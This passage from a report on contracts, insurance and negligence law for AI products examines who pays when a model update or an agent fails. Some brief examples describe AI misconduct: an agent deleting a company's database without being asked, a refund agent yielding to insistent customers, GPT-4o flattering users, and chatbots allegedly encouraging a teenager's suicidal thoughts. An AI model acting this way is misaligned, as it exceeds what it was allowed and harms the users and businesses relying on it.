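| OpenAI | At least six months for most fully released models, three for specialised ones, and as little as two weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | A date set at release, usually 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Standard deployments move to a newer model, unless the customer has opted out, in which case they stop working |

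Google has often redirected requests to another model instead of letting them fail. Gemini 3.7 Flash became fully available on 13 August 2026. By 8 October, eight weeks later, Google was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an integrator that had specified the older version received answers from the newer one. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices, says the same will happen to Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December 2026, two weeks after the announcement, which is less time than the supplier's agent needs to handle 60,000 conversations.

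Redirecting requests to a new model keeps the product running, but letting them fail may be safer for the supplier, because everybody notices when an agent stops answering. If the new model has a different weakness, the supplier may notice it only when it next checks its refunds.

The published terms can change too. Around late 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised six months' notice for most models, compared with 60 days now. OpenAI's stated minimum for fully released models is six months, but on 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for developers on 14 January 2027, three months later. One developer on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice", and another asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until it had "a genuine behavioral replacement". A supplier that depends on a notice period should have it written into a contract.

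OpenAI and Anthropic email retirement notices to the customers who are using the model, and Microsoft emails them to the owner of the subscription. If the integrator holds the account, the supplier learns of the retirement only when the integrator passes the message on. The integrator may hear nothing if the supplier holds the account. If the notice period is 60 days and live checking takes 22, the integrator and supplier have 38 days to pass on the message, choose a replacement and adapt the agent to it.

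The contract should say who must move the product to a new model when the old one is retired. Make is a platform on which businesses build automated workflows. When Anthropic retired two models, Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told users to choose a supported model themselves or their workflows would fail. That is reasonable for a cheap self-service tool. A client that has paid £200,000 for a finished agent would expect its integrator to do the work, but an integrator that has promised only to repair defects can argue that a model's retirement isn't a defect.

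The integrator has a point if the client knew the retirement date when it signed. In the Twickenham case, Jefford quotes an earlier judgment on how long the parts of a home must last. That depends on the part, and a boiler may have a much shorter expected life than a wall. A hosted model is more like the boiler. The supplier can't fairly complain that a model with an announced life of 18 months stopped after 18 months, but it has a good complaint if the integrator chose a model with four months left and did not mention it.

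### A duty that comes from sending updates

Companies that update their products may take on a legal duty by doing so. In its 2026 statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considered when somebody in the supply chain owes a duty of care to someone they have no contract with. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks an application developer (an integrator) or anyone else in the chain is more likely to have assumed such a duty if they have previously sent out updates to deal with risks of harm. This would include a model provider.

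The taskforce relied on Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association (2023), which concerned allegedly stolen cryptocurrency. The Court of Appeal held that the software's developers arguably owed duties to the currency's owners, because the developers controlled the software and fixed its bugs. The case is fairly thin support, since the court decided only that the argument deserved a trial, and the argument concerned a duty of loyalty rather than a duty of care.

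A&O Shearman note that a developer could avoid the duty by not updating its product, but they think two risks will probably outweigh that incentive. A court might find a duty anyway and treat the lack of updates as a breach, and a product without updates is more likely to cause a loss that leads to a claim. The first risk is small for a developer that would owe no duty without the updates. The second gives a stronger reason to update, at least if the developer expects to pay for some of those losses. If its contracts leave nearly all of them with the client, the developer has little reason to keep sending updates, and the client should require them in the contract.

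### Three ways to write the period

A fixed period of, for example, 12 months is the cheapest arrangement, because the integrator knows when its obligation ends. It works well for faults in the integrator's own instructions and tools, but badly if the model changes. If the integrator had handed over an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 August 2026, the agent would run on another model for the last eight months of the period, because Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. The integrator could truthfully say that the new model's weaknesses were not there at handover.

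Under a second arrangement, each change of model restarts the period. If every change brought another full year, the period might never end, and the integrator would be providing permanent maintenance without a fee. It would also have a reason to avoid better models. A 22-day restart would be long enough to check 60,000 conversations, which would take about 100 hours of staff time. The restarted period would cover only failures introduced by the new model. The integrator should pay for the check if it chose to change the model, and the supplier should pay if it proposed the change. If the provider forced the change, the integrator and supplier could split the cost or include one such change a year in the original price.

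The third arrangement is a continuing duty to monitor the agent and repair it, normally for an annual fee. It is mainly useful for catching sudden changes early. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year that a model change raises the failure rate from one in 20,000 to one in 2,000. Each day at the higher rate costs the supplier nearly £2,500 in extra improper refunds. If monitoring reveals the problem after 22 days, and the supplier would otherwise have taken six months to notice, it saves about £400,000 when the change happens, or £40,000 a year on average. Monitoring is therefore worth up to £40,000 a year to the supplier, and less if its own accounts staff would notice sooner.

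| Arrangement | What it costs | Who can carry it out if the integrator cannot alter the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed period | Least at first, but the supplier bears the risk of later models | The integrator can change instructions and tools while the accepted version remains available |
| Short period restarted by each change | One round of checks for each new model | The integrator can test and adapt the agent, if it learns of the change in time |
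| Continuing duty | An annual fee, and a risk the integrator will want to cap | The supplier can count refunds and the integrator can restrict the agent or replace the model, but only the provider can correct the model itself |

An integrator that uses a model through an API should not promise to repair the model. Further training on the client's own examples used to partly solve this problem, but OpenAI is closing its self-service training. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. The integrator can still rewrite the instructions, add a second model to check refunds or move the agent to another provider, but each change takes time to test.

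The integrator can act much faster on the refund tool. The supplier should ask it to promise that, within a day of a warning, every refund above £200 will need a staff member's approval until the agent's performance returns to the promised rate. The supplier should also be free to switch the agent off immediately without losing its claim, even though the integrator normally has the right to attempt a repair first. After the GPT-4o update, a response within a day would have been quicker than waiting for the provider, which took until Tuesday to finish restoring the old version.

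A sensible contract would combine the three: a year for the integrator's own work, 22 days after each new model, and a paid duty to monitor and restrict the agent for as long as the supplier uses it. A small client may find the monitoring fee too high relative to its possible losses, but it can get most of the protection by keeping the £200 limit permanently and checking larger refunds by hand.

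## Supplier terms, liability caps and the integrator's unrecovered loss

Monitoring can shorten a failure, but someone still has to pay for the damage. The electricity supplier negotiated its contract with the integrator and may have obtained strict promises about the refund agent. The integrator probably accepted the model provider's standard terms, under which the provider promises very little. The integrator can therefore owe the electricity supplier far more than it can recover from the model provider.

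### What the model providers promise

Anthropic supplies its models and their answers "as is" under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026. It disclaims fitness for any particular purpose and does not promise that answers will be accurate. The customer must judge whether the answers suit its use and whether a person should review them. Here the customer is the integrator, which the electricity supplier is paying to get those judgements right.

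Anthropic's terms exclude liability for indirect losses, which they define to include lost profits, revenue and data. They cap Anthropic's liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Both limits apply even if the customer sues for negligence or under strict product liability. They also protect the customer if Anthropic sues it, except under an indemnity.

OpenAI promises slightly more. Its business agreement of May 2025 warranted that the services would match their documentation in all material respects, but disclaimed fitness for purpose and did not promise to correct defects. It capped liability at 12 months' payments, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A new version took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same exceptions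 from the new version. It summarises the new cap as 12 months' spending.

The documentation warranty would help an integrator if the model stopped accepting a file type the manual listed as supported. It is much less useful for an alignment failure, because a manual is unlikely to state how often the model gives in to an insistent customer.

OpenAI's customers can also end their contracts if an update materially reduces what the service can do. They have five business days from OpenAI's notice to decide, but the electricity supplier needs 22 days to check 60,000 conversations. This right also depends on OpenAI sending the notice, which it would not do for a weakness it had missed, as it missed GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users.

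Google Cloud gives no warranty or indemnity for previews of unfinished products, and it limits its liability for them to $25,000 or the ordinary cap in the customer's agreement, whichever is lower. OpenAI's 2025 agreement accepted no liability for beta services. An integrator that builds on a preview to get a new model early therefore gives up much of the limited protection it would otherwise have.

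### Copyright cover and harmful behaviour

All three providers indemnify their business customers against one kind of claim, that the model infringed somebody's intellectual property. Google Cloud describes two such indemnities, one for the data it used in training and one for what its models generate, and lists the services that qualify, including generally available versions of Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI exempt their indemnities from their liability caps. The provider might pay a publisher's whole claim if the refund agent reproduced a page of a book, but the indemnity would not cover the loss if the agent gave away £250,000 in refunds.

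Even the copyright indemnity has a large gap for integrators. Anthropic does not pay to the extent that a claim arises from combining its service with technology from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output that somebody has modified or used with other companies' products, as well as customers who switched off OpenAI's safety features. Integrators routinely combine models with other technology, so an integrator should ask the provider to confirm in writing that the indemnity covers its product.

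Providers have some reason to cover copyright claims but not the model's behaviour. The provider chose the training data, and a single licence or settlement can resolve a dispute over that data for all its customers. But the cost of an improper refund depends on a refund policy that the provider has never seen. Providers also refuse cover most explicitly where bad behaviour could do the most damage. For instance, OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* disclaims liability for any advice, diagnosis or treatment that a patient receives.

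The customer also has to indemnify the provider. OpenAI's 2025 agreement made customers cover outsiders' claims related to the customers' own applications, and the liability cap did not limit that duty. If an outsider sued OpenAI over the refund agent, OpenAI could ask the integrator to pay, perhaps even if the model caused the failure. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, covering claims related to data the customer supplied or to use that broke Anthropic's rules. An integrator with any bargaining power should ask for an exception for claims the model causes.

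### Consumer terms and two studies of them

A business can end up on consumer terms unintentionally, for example when an employee uses a personal account for work. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a separate contract from its commercial terms. They cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 and an amount based on what the user paid, as quoted in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026).

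Treude compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, including Cursor, the tool PocketOS was using when it lost its database. Two researchers separately classified what the documents said about ownership, responsibility, data and delegated use. The companies typically gave users rights in the tools' output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. Cursor also required users to indemnify it against claims arising from unauthorised use, breaches of law or content they submitted.

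Treude's most useful observation is that these terms treat an agent's actions as the user's own, no matter how much the agent decided for itself. OpenAI's terms of November 2026 explicitly make users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf, including payments, and for supervising them. That is reasonable when the user approves each step, but harder to defend when an agent does something nobody requested, as the one at PocketOS did.

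*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) covers only consumers. It examines 21 documents governing six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat) in the versions available on 6 November 2025. Two people answered 59 questions about each service's terms, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them resolve disagreements. All six companies disclaimed any assurance of quality, even to paying users, and reserved the right to change the service without notice. None clearly described the features users were getting.

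The researchers argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. They left out business accounts, so their finding does not directly apply to an integrator. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms contain many of the same disclaimers, but a business usually has fewer legal grounds to challenge them than a consumer does.

### Back-to-back terms

An integrator can protect itself with back-to-back contracts, in which it promises its client only what the provider has promised the integrator. If the provider promises that its model will match the documentation and accepts liability up to £40,000, the integrator makes the same promise to its client with the same limit. It then never owes more for a fault in the model than it can recover. Lord Wilberforce assumed a chain of this kind when he held the roofers liable for the crumbling tiles.

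The electricity supplier has little reason to accept this. It is paying £200,000 for an agent that handles refunds properly, and an "as is" term would leave it with most of the loss when the model fails. A competing integrator may commit to a failure rate to win the work. The first integrator then has to match that offer, but it cannot get a similar commitment from a provider that sells to thousands of customers on standard terms.

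Terms that match at signing can also diverge later, because Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, while the integrator's contract with its client may run for years. The two disputes may go to different tribunals too. A British integrator has to take a claim against Anthropic to arbitration in Dublin, while the electricity supplier will probably sue the integrator in an English court. The integrator would lose both cases if the court decided that the model caused the refunds and the arbitrator decided that the integrator's instructions did.

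Google Cloud offers a partial solution for clients that buy its services through a reseller but also have an agreement with Google. The client can claim from Google directly, with a cap that depends on the fees the client paid the reseller. But Google is not liable to the extent that the client has already claimed damages from the reseller for the same event, so it matters whom the client pursues first. The arrangement covers only Google's services, not what an integrator has built on them.

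### The £250,000 loss

Suppose the provider updates the model behind the refund agent, and the agent starts granting an improper refund once in 2,000 conversations instead of once in 20,000. Nobody notices for three months, during which the agent handles 250,000 conversations and grants 125 improper refunds, costing the electricity supplier £250,000. The integrator had promised to cover every improper refund in any quarter in which the agent missed its promised rate. It pays the provider about 4p per conversation, or £40,000 a year, so it can recover at most that amount from the provider.

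If the integrator's contract with the supplier has no liability cap, the integrator pays the supplier £250,000, recovers £40,000 from the provider and bears the other £210,000, which is more than it charged for the agent. If the contract caps the integrator's liability at £100,000, the integrator pays £100,000, recovers the same £40,000 from the provider and bears £60,000. The supplier bears the remaining £150,000 of its loss.

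The integrator is likely to recover even less than this, because a cap is only a maximum. A provider that supplied its model "as is" and took reasonable care over the update has probably not breached its contract, and so owes nothing. It could also argue that the refunds are an indirect loss, which its terms exclude.

| Integrator's promise to the client | Who bears the £250,000 if the provider pays up to its cap | Who bears it if the provider owes nothing |
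|---|---|---|
| No cap | Provider £40,000, integrator £210,000 | Integrator £250,000 |
| £100,000 cap | Provider £40,000, integrator £60,000, client £150,000 | Integrator £100,000, client £150,000 |
| Back-to-back terms | Provider £40,000, client £210,000 | Client £250,000 |

A cap based on fees has odd effects. If the bad update arrives three months after launch, the integrator can recover no more than the £10,000 it has paid in fees by then. If the provider halves its prices, its maximum liability eventually halves too, although an improper refund still costs £2,000.

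How much the integrator can recover also depends on how many clients it has. An integrator with ten clients like the electricity supplier pays £400,000 a year in fees, so its cap is £400,000. If only one client's agent failed, the cap would cover the whole £250,000 loss. But a bad model update would probably affect all ten agents at once and cause losses of £2.5 million, and the integrator would again recover only £40,000 per client. The cap is therefore least adequate for faults in the model itself, which the provider is best placed to fix.

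### Why the caps are low

Anthropic's terms describe the limits on liability as "an essential basis of the bargain". The usual justification is that a provider cannot see or price each use of its model. It charges about the same for an answer about opening hours as for one that triggers a £2,000 refund. This justification draws support from Wang and colleagues' point that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses.

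Full cover would also be expensive. If there is a one in ten chance each year of an update like the one above, covering the £210,000 beyond the cap would cost £21,000 a year on average, which is more than half the integrator's bill for the model. Customers with harmless uses would not want to pay a share of that. A bad update would also produce claims from everyone at once. With a thousand clients like the electricity supplier, the provider would face £250 million of losses in one quarter.

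Customers could tell the provider what is at stake. Parcel carriers can't see what is in each box, so they sell extra cover to customers who declare a higher value. A model provider could likewise sell a liability cap of five times the annual fees. In the example, the provider would then bear £200,000, and an integrator with no cap on its liability to its client would bear £50,000. The provider could refuse to sell this cover to integrators that let their agents make large payments without approval.

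A provider doesn't need to know an integrator's refund policy to promise that a fixed version will stay the same, or to promise to pay more compensation if it substitutes another version without notice. That makes a low liability cap hard to justify for changes the provider makes on its own initiative. A low cap is easier to justify when the integrator tested a version, chose it and then used it for something risky.

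### When a court strikes out a cap

In English law, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stops a business from excluding or limiting its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. For other losses caused by its negligence, the business can rely on a cap only if the cap is reasonable. The same test applies to a cap on liability for breaking a contractual promise that binds the business regardless of fault, if it contracted on its own written standard terms.

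The court considers whether the term was fair when the parties signed. It can look at their bargaining strength and whether the customer could have found better terms elsewhere. If the term limits liability to a sum of money, the court must also consider what the business could afford to pay and whether it could have bought insurance.

ICL, the computer company in the St Albans case, lost on this point. An error in its software led the council to overcount its taxpayers and set a local tax too low, which cost the council about £1.3 million. ICL's standard terms capped its liability at £100,000, although it had £50 million of insurance. The judge held that the cap was unreasonable, and the Court of Appeal agreed. In Watford Electronics v Sanderson (2001), however, the Court of Appeal upheld a software company's cap at the price its customer had paid. Two experienced businesses had negotiated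 that contract, and the judges were reluctant to release one of them from what it had agreed.

A £100,000 cap that the electricity supplier had negotiated would therefore probably be upheld, but the same cap in a well-insured integrator's standard terms would be more likely to be struck down. If the court finds a cap unreasonable, it can't substitute a higher one, so the integrator has no cap and its share of the loss goes from £60,000 back to £210,000.

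The integrator may not be able to use the same argument against the provider. Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with British customers, and the English Act generally overrides a business's choice of foreign law only if the main purpose of that choice was to evade the Act. Ireland's own rules on unfair terms give much less protection to a business that buys a service. For customers outside Europe, Anthropic's terms choose Californian law. In New England Country Foods v VanLaw (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful wrongs, but it left businesses free to cap liability for an ordinary breach of contract. The exception for wilful wrongs would not cover a careless model update.

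A British integrator can lose the cap on its liability to the client while the provider's cap on liability to the integrator still applies. It can reduce that risk by offering the client a choice between a lower price with a £100,000 cap and a higher price with more cover, and keeping a record of the offer. A client that chose the cheaper option would find it difficult to argue later that the cap was unfair.

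### Insurance

Ordinary insurance could cover only some of the integrator's unrecovered loss. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and damage to property, and cyber insurance mostly covers hacking and lost data. Professional indemnity insurance is the most likely to cover the loss, but it commonly excludes liability for promises stricter than reasonable care. If the integrator took reasonable care and owes the £250,000 only because it promised a failure rate, its insurer may refuse to pay.

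Many older policies did not mention AI, so policyholders could fairly argue that they were covered, but insurers have begun to add explicit exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion, covering claims arising from any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional firms. A consultant that occasionally uses a chatbot might accept such a clause, but it would leave an integrator with almost no cover, because everything an integrator sells uses AI.

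Insurers' exclusions for AI may also affect whether a court finds a liability cap fair. English courts consider whether a business could have insured against a loss, so a supplier can more easily defend a low cap if insurers will not cover AI. If a court upheld the cap, the client could not claim for losses above it, and no insurer would cover them.

Specialist cover has appeared at the same time. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did in Armilla's first assessment. This type of policy suits the risk of a bad model update much better than professional indemnity insurance.

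The integrator would still have to check exactly what triggers a payout. When the refund agent's failure rate rises tenfold, the share of conversations without an improper refund falls only from 99.995 per cent to 99.95 per cent. A policy that pays only if accuracy drops by five percentage points would pay nothing towards the £250,000. The integrator needs a policy with a trigger based on the number of improper refunds and a threshold close to the one in its contract with the client.

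### Public buyers' clauses

Governments have more bargaining power than an electricity supplier, and some use model contract clauses to ask for better terms. In March 2025, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses require suppliers to manage risks, document their systems and allow for human oversight. They are voluntary and leave liability, acceptance and payment to the main contract. A city that attaches them will learn more about the system it is buying, but they don't change the supplier's £100,000 liability cap.

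Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model clauses that government buyers can add to their contracts to require sellers to get permission before using AI in their services. With such a clause, the department could have learned about the AI tool used in Deloitte's report before it received any invented references. But disclosure mainly helps a buyer prevent or prove a failure, and the buyer still has to negotiate who pays for the failure.

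US law generally prevents federal agencies from promising the open-ended indemnities in providers' standard terms. Google's 2025 terms for federal buyers therefore drop the customer's duty to indemnify Google if the law forbids the customer to accept it.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys centrally for federal agencies, published a proposed AI clause that would go much further. Under the draft, the government could use an AI system for any lawful purpose, and the clause would override conflicting commercial terms. The contractor, often an integrator or reseller, would also be responsible for its AI suppliers' compliance. It would have to promise the government any lawful use of a model, even though its contract with the provider requires it to follow a usage policy that may forbid some lawful uses. Unless the provider agreed to an exception before the integrator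 bid, the integrator would have to break one of the two contracts whenever an agency asked for a use the policy forbids.

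## Negligence and product liability towards outsiders

Liability caps and indemnities bind only the companies that agreed to them. If an AI product injures somebody who never accepted the model provider's terms, the provider cannot hold that person to a cap of 12 months' fees. Outsiders also cannot normally rely on promises made to somebody else. If the integrator exceeds the failure rate it promised the electricity supplier, the supplier can claim for breach of that promise, but its customers cannot.

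Outsiders depend on rules that apply without a contract, mainly negligence and strict liability for defective products. A person can be a customer of one company and an outsider to another. For example, a teenager who signs up for a chatbot app accepts the app maker's terms but usually has no contract with the company that supplied the model.

### The component-part rule

American product liability is mostly state law, and judges made much of it. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises such law in its Restatements, which a state's courts can choose to follow. Section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability gives the full wording of the component-parts doctrine mentioned earlier. It makes the supplier of a part liable in two situations:

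1. The part itself is defective, and the defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier participates substantially in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 as an accurate statement of the state's law. The Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, quotes a similar rule from the California Supreme Court.

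In other situations the supplier is generally not liable. According to an article published by The Florida Bar, the supplier also does not have to warn people about the finished product. After deaths linked to a portable generator, plaintiffs claimed that Fuji had failed to warn users of the generator's risks. The trial judge found that Fuji had made only the engine and owed the victims no duty, according to the Fifth Circuit. If engine makers had such a duty, they would have to second-guess the design of every machine that contained their engines, although each machine's maker understands that design better.

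### Google and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer died by suicide at 14 in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations about Google's role.

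The founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google declined to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and started the company. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. From 2023 Google also supplied cloud computing and specialised chips, and she said the product would not have existed without them. In August 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

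Google asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the component-part claim proceed. She said Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public, but Garcia had alleged that Google contributed directly to the design. The judge also thought the cloud services supported the claim that Google had participated substantially in the integration. She contrasted Google with a seat maker in an earlier case, where the court had found that designing seats together with a car company was not enough.

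Her reliance on cloud services is the weakest part of this reasoning. Chips affect how fast a chatbot answers, but they don't make it pretend to be human, which was the defect Garcia alleged. If renting out chips counts as helping design a chatbot, then many cloud companies help design their customers' products. The alleged contribution of the model itself is a better basis for the claim.

Judge Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. The judge said that if Garcia's allegations were true, it was plausible to infer that Google knew the app was defective. This theory could make a model provider liable even where the component-part rule would protect it, because providers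 test their models for dangerous behaviour and keep the results. But a provider that knows its model has a weakness may not know that a particular integrator has built a defective product with it.

The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations, because American courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. On negligence, the judge held that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control.

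None of this established that Google had done anything wrong. At that stage a judge must assume that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a claim. Google denied having created the app "or any component part of it" (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*, 2025), and the judge had not yet considered its evidence. The parties settled before trial. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen it for good cause.

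In the Character AI case, the judge required either a defective part or substantial participation in the integration before a model supplier could be strictly liable, and a ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* therefore reads too much into the ruling when it suggests that any company that supplies a model could be strictly liable for whatever others build with it.

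### Selling access, helping to build, and supplying a harmful model

A provider that only sells API access on standard terms is in much the same position as the engine maker. If its model is sound and a toymaker puts it in a talking bear without suitable filters, the toymaker is liable for the harm the bear causes. It is also uncertain whether access to a model counts as a product. In an article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan discusses private access to a model as one of the limits on the scope of product liability, and develops negligence as an alternative.

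The provider may also be liable if its engineers help to build the product. According to the Restatement's commentary, a supplier can participate substantially by helping to modify the product's design to accept its part, or by playing a large role in choosing the part. Technical advice about the part is not enough by itself. Suppose the provider's engineers work with the toymaker for a month and recommend removing a filter because it makes the bear slow to answer. If the bear then tells a child how to light matches, the provider could be liable even though the model was sound. If the engineers had only explained how to connect the bear to the API, the provider would probably not be liable on this basis.

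A model that encourages self-harm in whatever product it is used in could be a defective part, and its provider could then be liable without having helped any integrator. Providers train their models to behave in particular ways and can train them differently, so a general-purpose model is not much like a raw material. This weakens a defence the provider might raise from the Restatement's commentary, which says that basic materials such as sand cannot be defectively designed, so the buyer is to blame for using them unsuitably.

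The provider has a better argument if the court separates design from expression, as Judge Conway did. Character Technologies could have added age checks, but a company that supplies only a model has no user accounts to check, and users encounter its work almost entirely as words. A court could therefore treat the app as a defective product and the model as outside product liability. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog calls the line between design and expression illusory, although it would treat neither as a product. It seems more sensible to count training as design, because rewarding a model during training for keeping users talking is as much a design decision as leaving out an age check.

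Later lawsuits have mostly concerned other questions. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 American liability cases against AI developers. In February 2026 a California Superior Court judge granted coordination of a group of suits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). One was brought by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI says that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to contact crisis services.

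These cases are a poor test of the component-part rule because OpenAI made both the model and the finished product. A ruling on whether a learned tendency to encourage a suicidal user is a design defect could still affect companies that only supply models. In a separate Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

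### Who owes a duty in England

English judges have few decisions on AI to work from. In a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues and published in July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce tries to predict what judges would decide. The statement binds no court, though Mills & Reeve expect it to be highly influential. Where contracts don't settle liability, the taskforce expects most claims to be in negligence.

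People who use AI carelessly are the most exposed to liability. A radiologist owes the patient a duty of care whether or not software helps to read the scan. The company that made the software may owe one too. The taskforce's test, as reported by A&O Shearman, is whether the company knew or should have known that the software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. A company that makes such a narrow tool can hardly claim that it did not expect anyone to use it on patients.

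The taskforce thinks a foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. If an integrator turned a general model into a tool for reading scans and never tested it on scans, an injured patient would probably have a claim against the integrator and not the model provider. But the taskforce also thinks a developer may owe a duty when foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm, according to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). It thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

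A developer that owes a duty is liable in negligence only if it was careless. The claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system went wrong. A provider that had tested for flattery and found none would have a much better defence than one that had not tested for it.

Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to prove carelessness, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover pure software such as the agent that handles the electricity supplier's refunds. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that although the Act treats electricity as a product, the taskforce rejected the idea that an AI system is electricity just because electrical signals carry its answers.

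### Duties that a hospital cannot pass on

A client sued for negligence can often defend itself by showing that it chose a competent integrator and supervised the product sensibly. That defence is not available where the client owes a non-delegable duty, as hospitals do to their patients and employers do to their staff. The client then remains responsible for whether the work is done carefully, even if it pays somebody else to do it.

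The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, using an outside company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. It cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it took on. Mishcon de Reya note that the taskforce added this analysis after consulting on its draft.

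The trust can then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only if the developer was also liable to the patient. A claim may succeed against the maker of the diagnostic tool, but is less likely to succeed against the provider of the model inside it, which may not have owed the patient a duty. The trust needs an indemnity for cases where it can't get a contribution, and Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) stresses the importance of strong indemnities in procurement contracts.

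The electricity supplier would not normally owe its customers a duty of this kind, because most people who ask about a bill have not placed themselves in its care. In Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a school could owe such a duty to a pupil during a swimming lesson run by a contractor, relying on the pupil's vulnerability and the school's responsibility for her care during the school day.

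### Purely financial loss

Negligence law protects people and their property much better than it protects their income. In Spartan Steel v Martin, decided in 1972, a contractor carelessly cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory had to remove the metal in its furnace, which lost £368 in value, and it lost the £400 profit it would have made on that batch. It also lost £1,767 in profit on four more batches it could not process while the power was off. The Court of Appeal awarded the first two sums but not the third, which did not result from damage to the factory's property.

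Suppose the electricity supplier lets its agent disconnect customers who have not paid, and the agent wrongly cuts off a restaurant. Food worth £3,000 spoils, and the restaurant has to close for an evening, losing £5,000 in profit on meals it could otherwise have served. The restaurant can claim against the supplier under their contract. If it sues the integrator in negligence, it may recover the £3,000 but probably not the £5,000, because that loss is purely financial.

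The rule also affects clients. In the earlier example of a bad model update, the electricity supplier lost £250,000 in improper refunds. The update caused no injury or property damage, so the supplier would struggle to recover the money from the model provider in negligence. The car-rental firms that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database would have the same difficulty in an English claim against Cursor or Anthropic.

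Without some limit like this rule, a moment's carelessness could create more liability than any company could pay. A cut cable can close every shop in a district, and a bad model update can affect thousands of companies at once. The rule still looks arbitrary when only one business has lost money. Many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss in a similar way, and American product liability generally does not cover such losses.

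LawTeacher's *Economic Loss Lecture* explains that the main English exceptions apply when a defendant made a careless statement or assumed responsibility to the claimant. So if the model provider's staff assured the electricity supplier that a model was safe for refunds, the supplier might have a claim in negligence even if the assurance was not a contractual promise.

### When a business answers for its chatbot

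Jake Moffatt's loss was purely financial too. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), the small-claims tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot's answer about bereavement fares as a negligent misrepresentation by the airline. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The airline pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule. The tribunal replied that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

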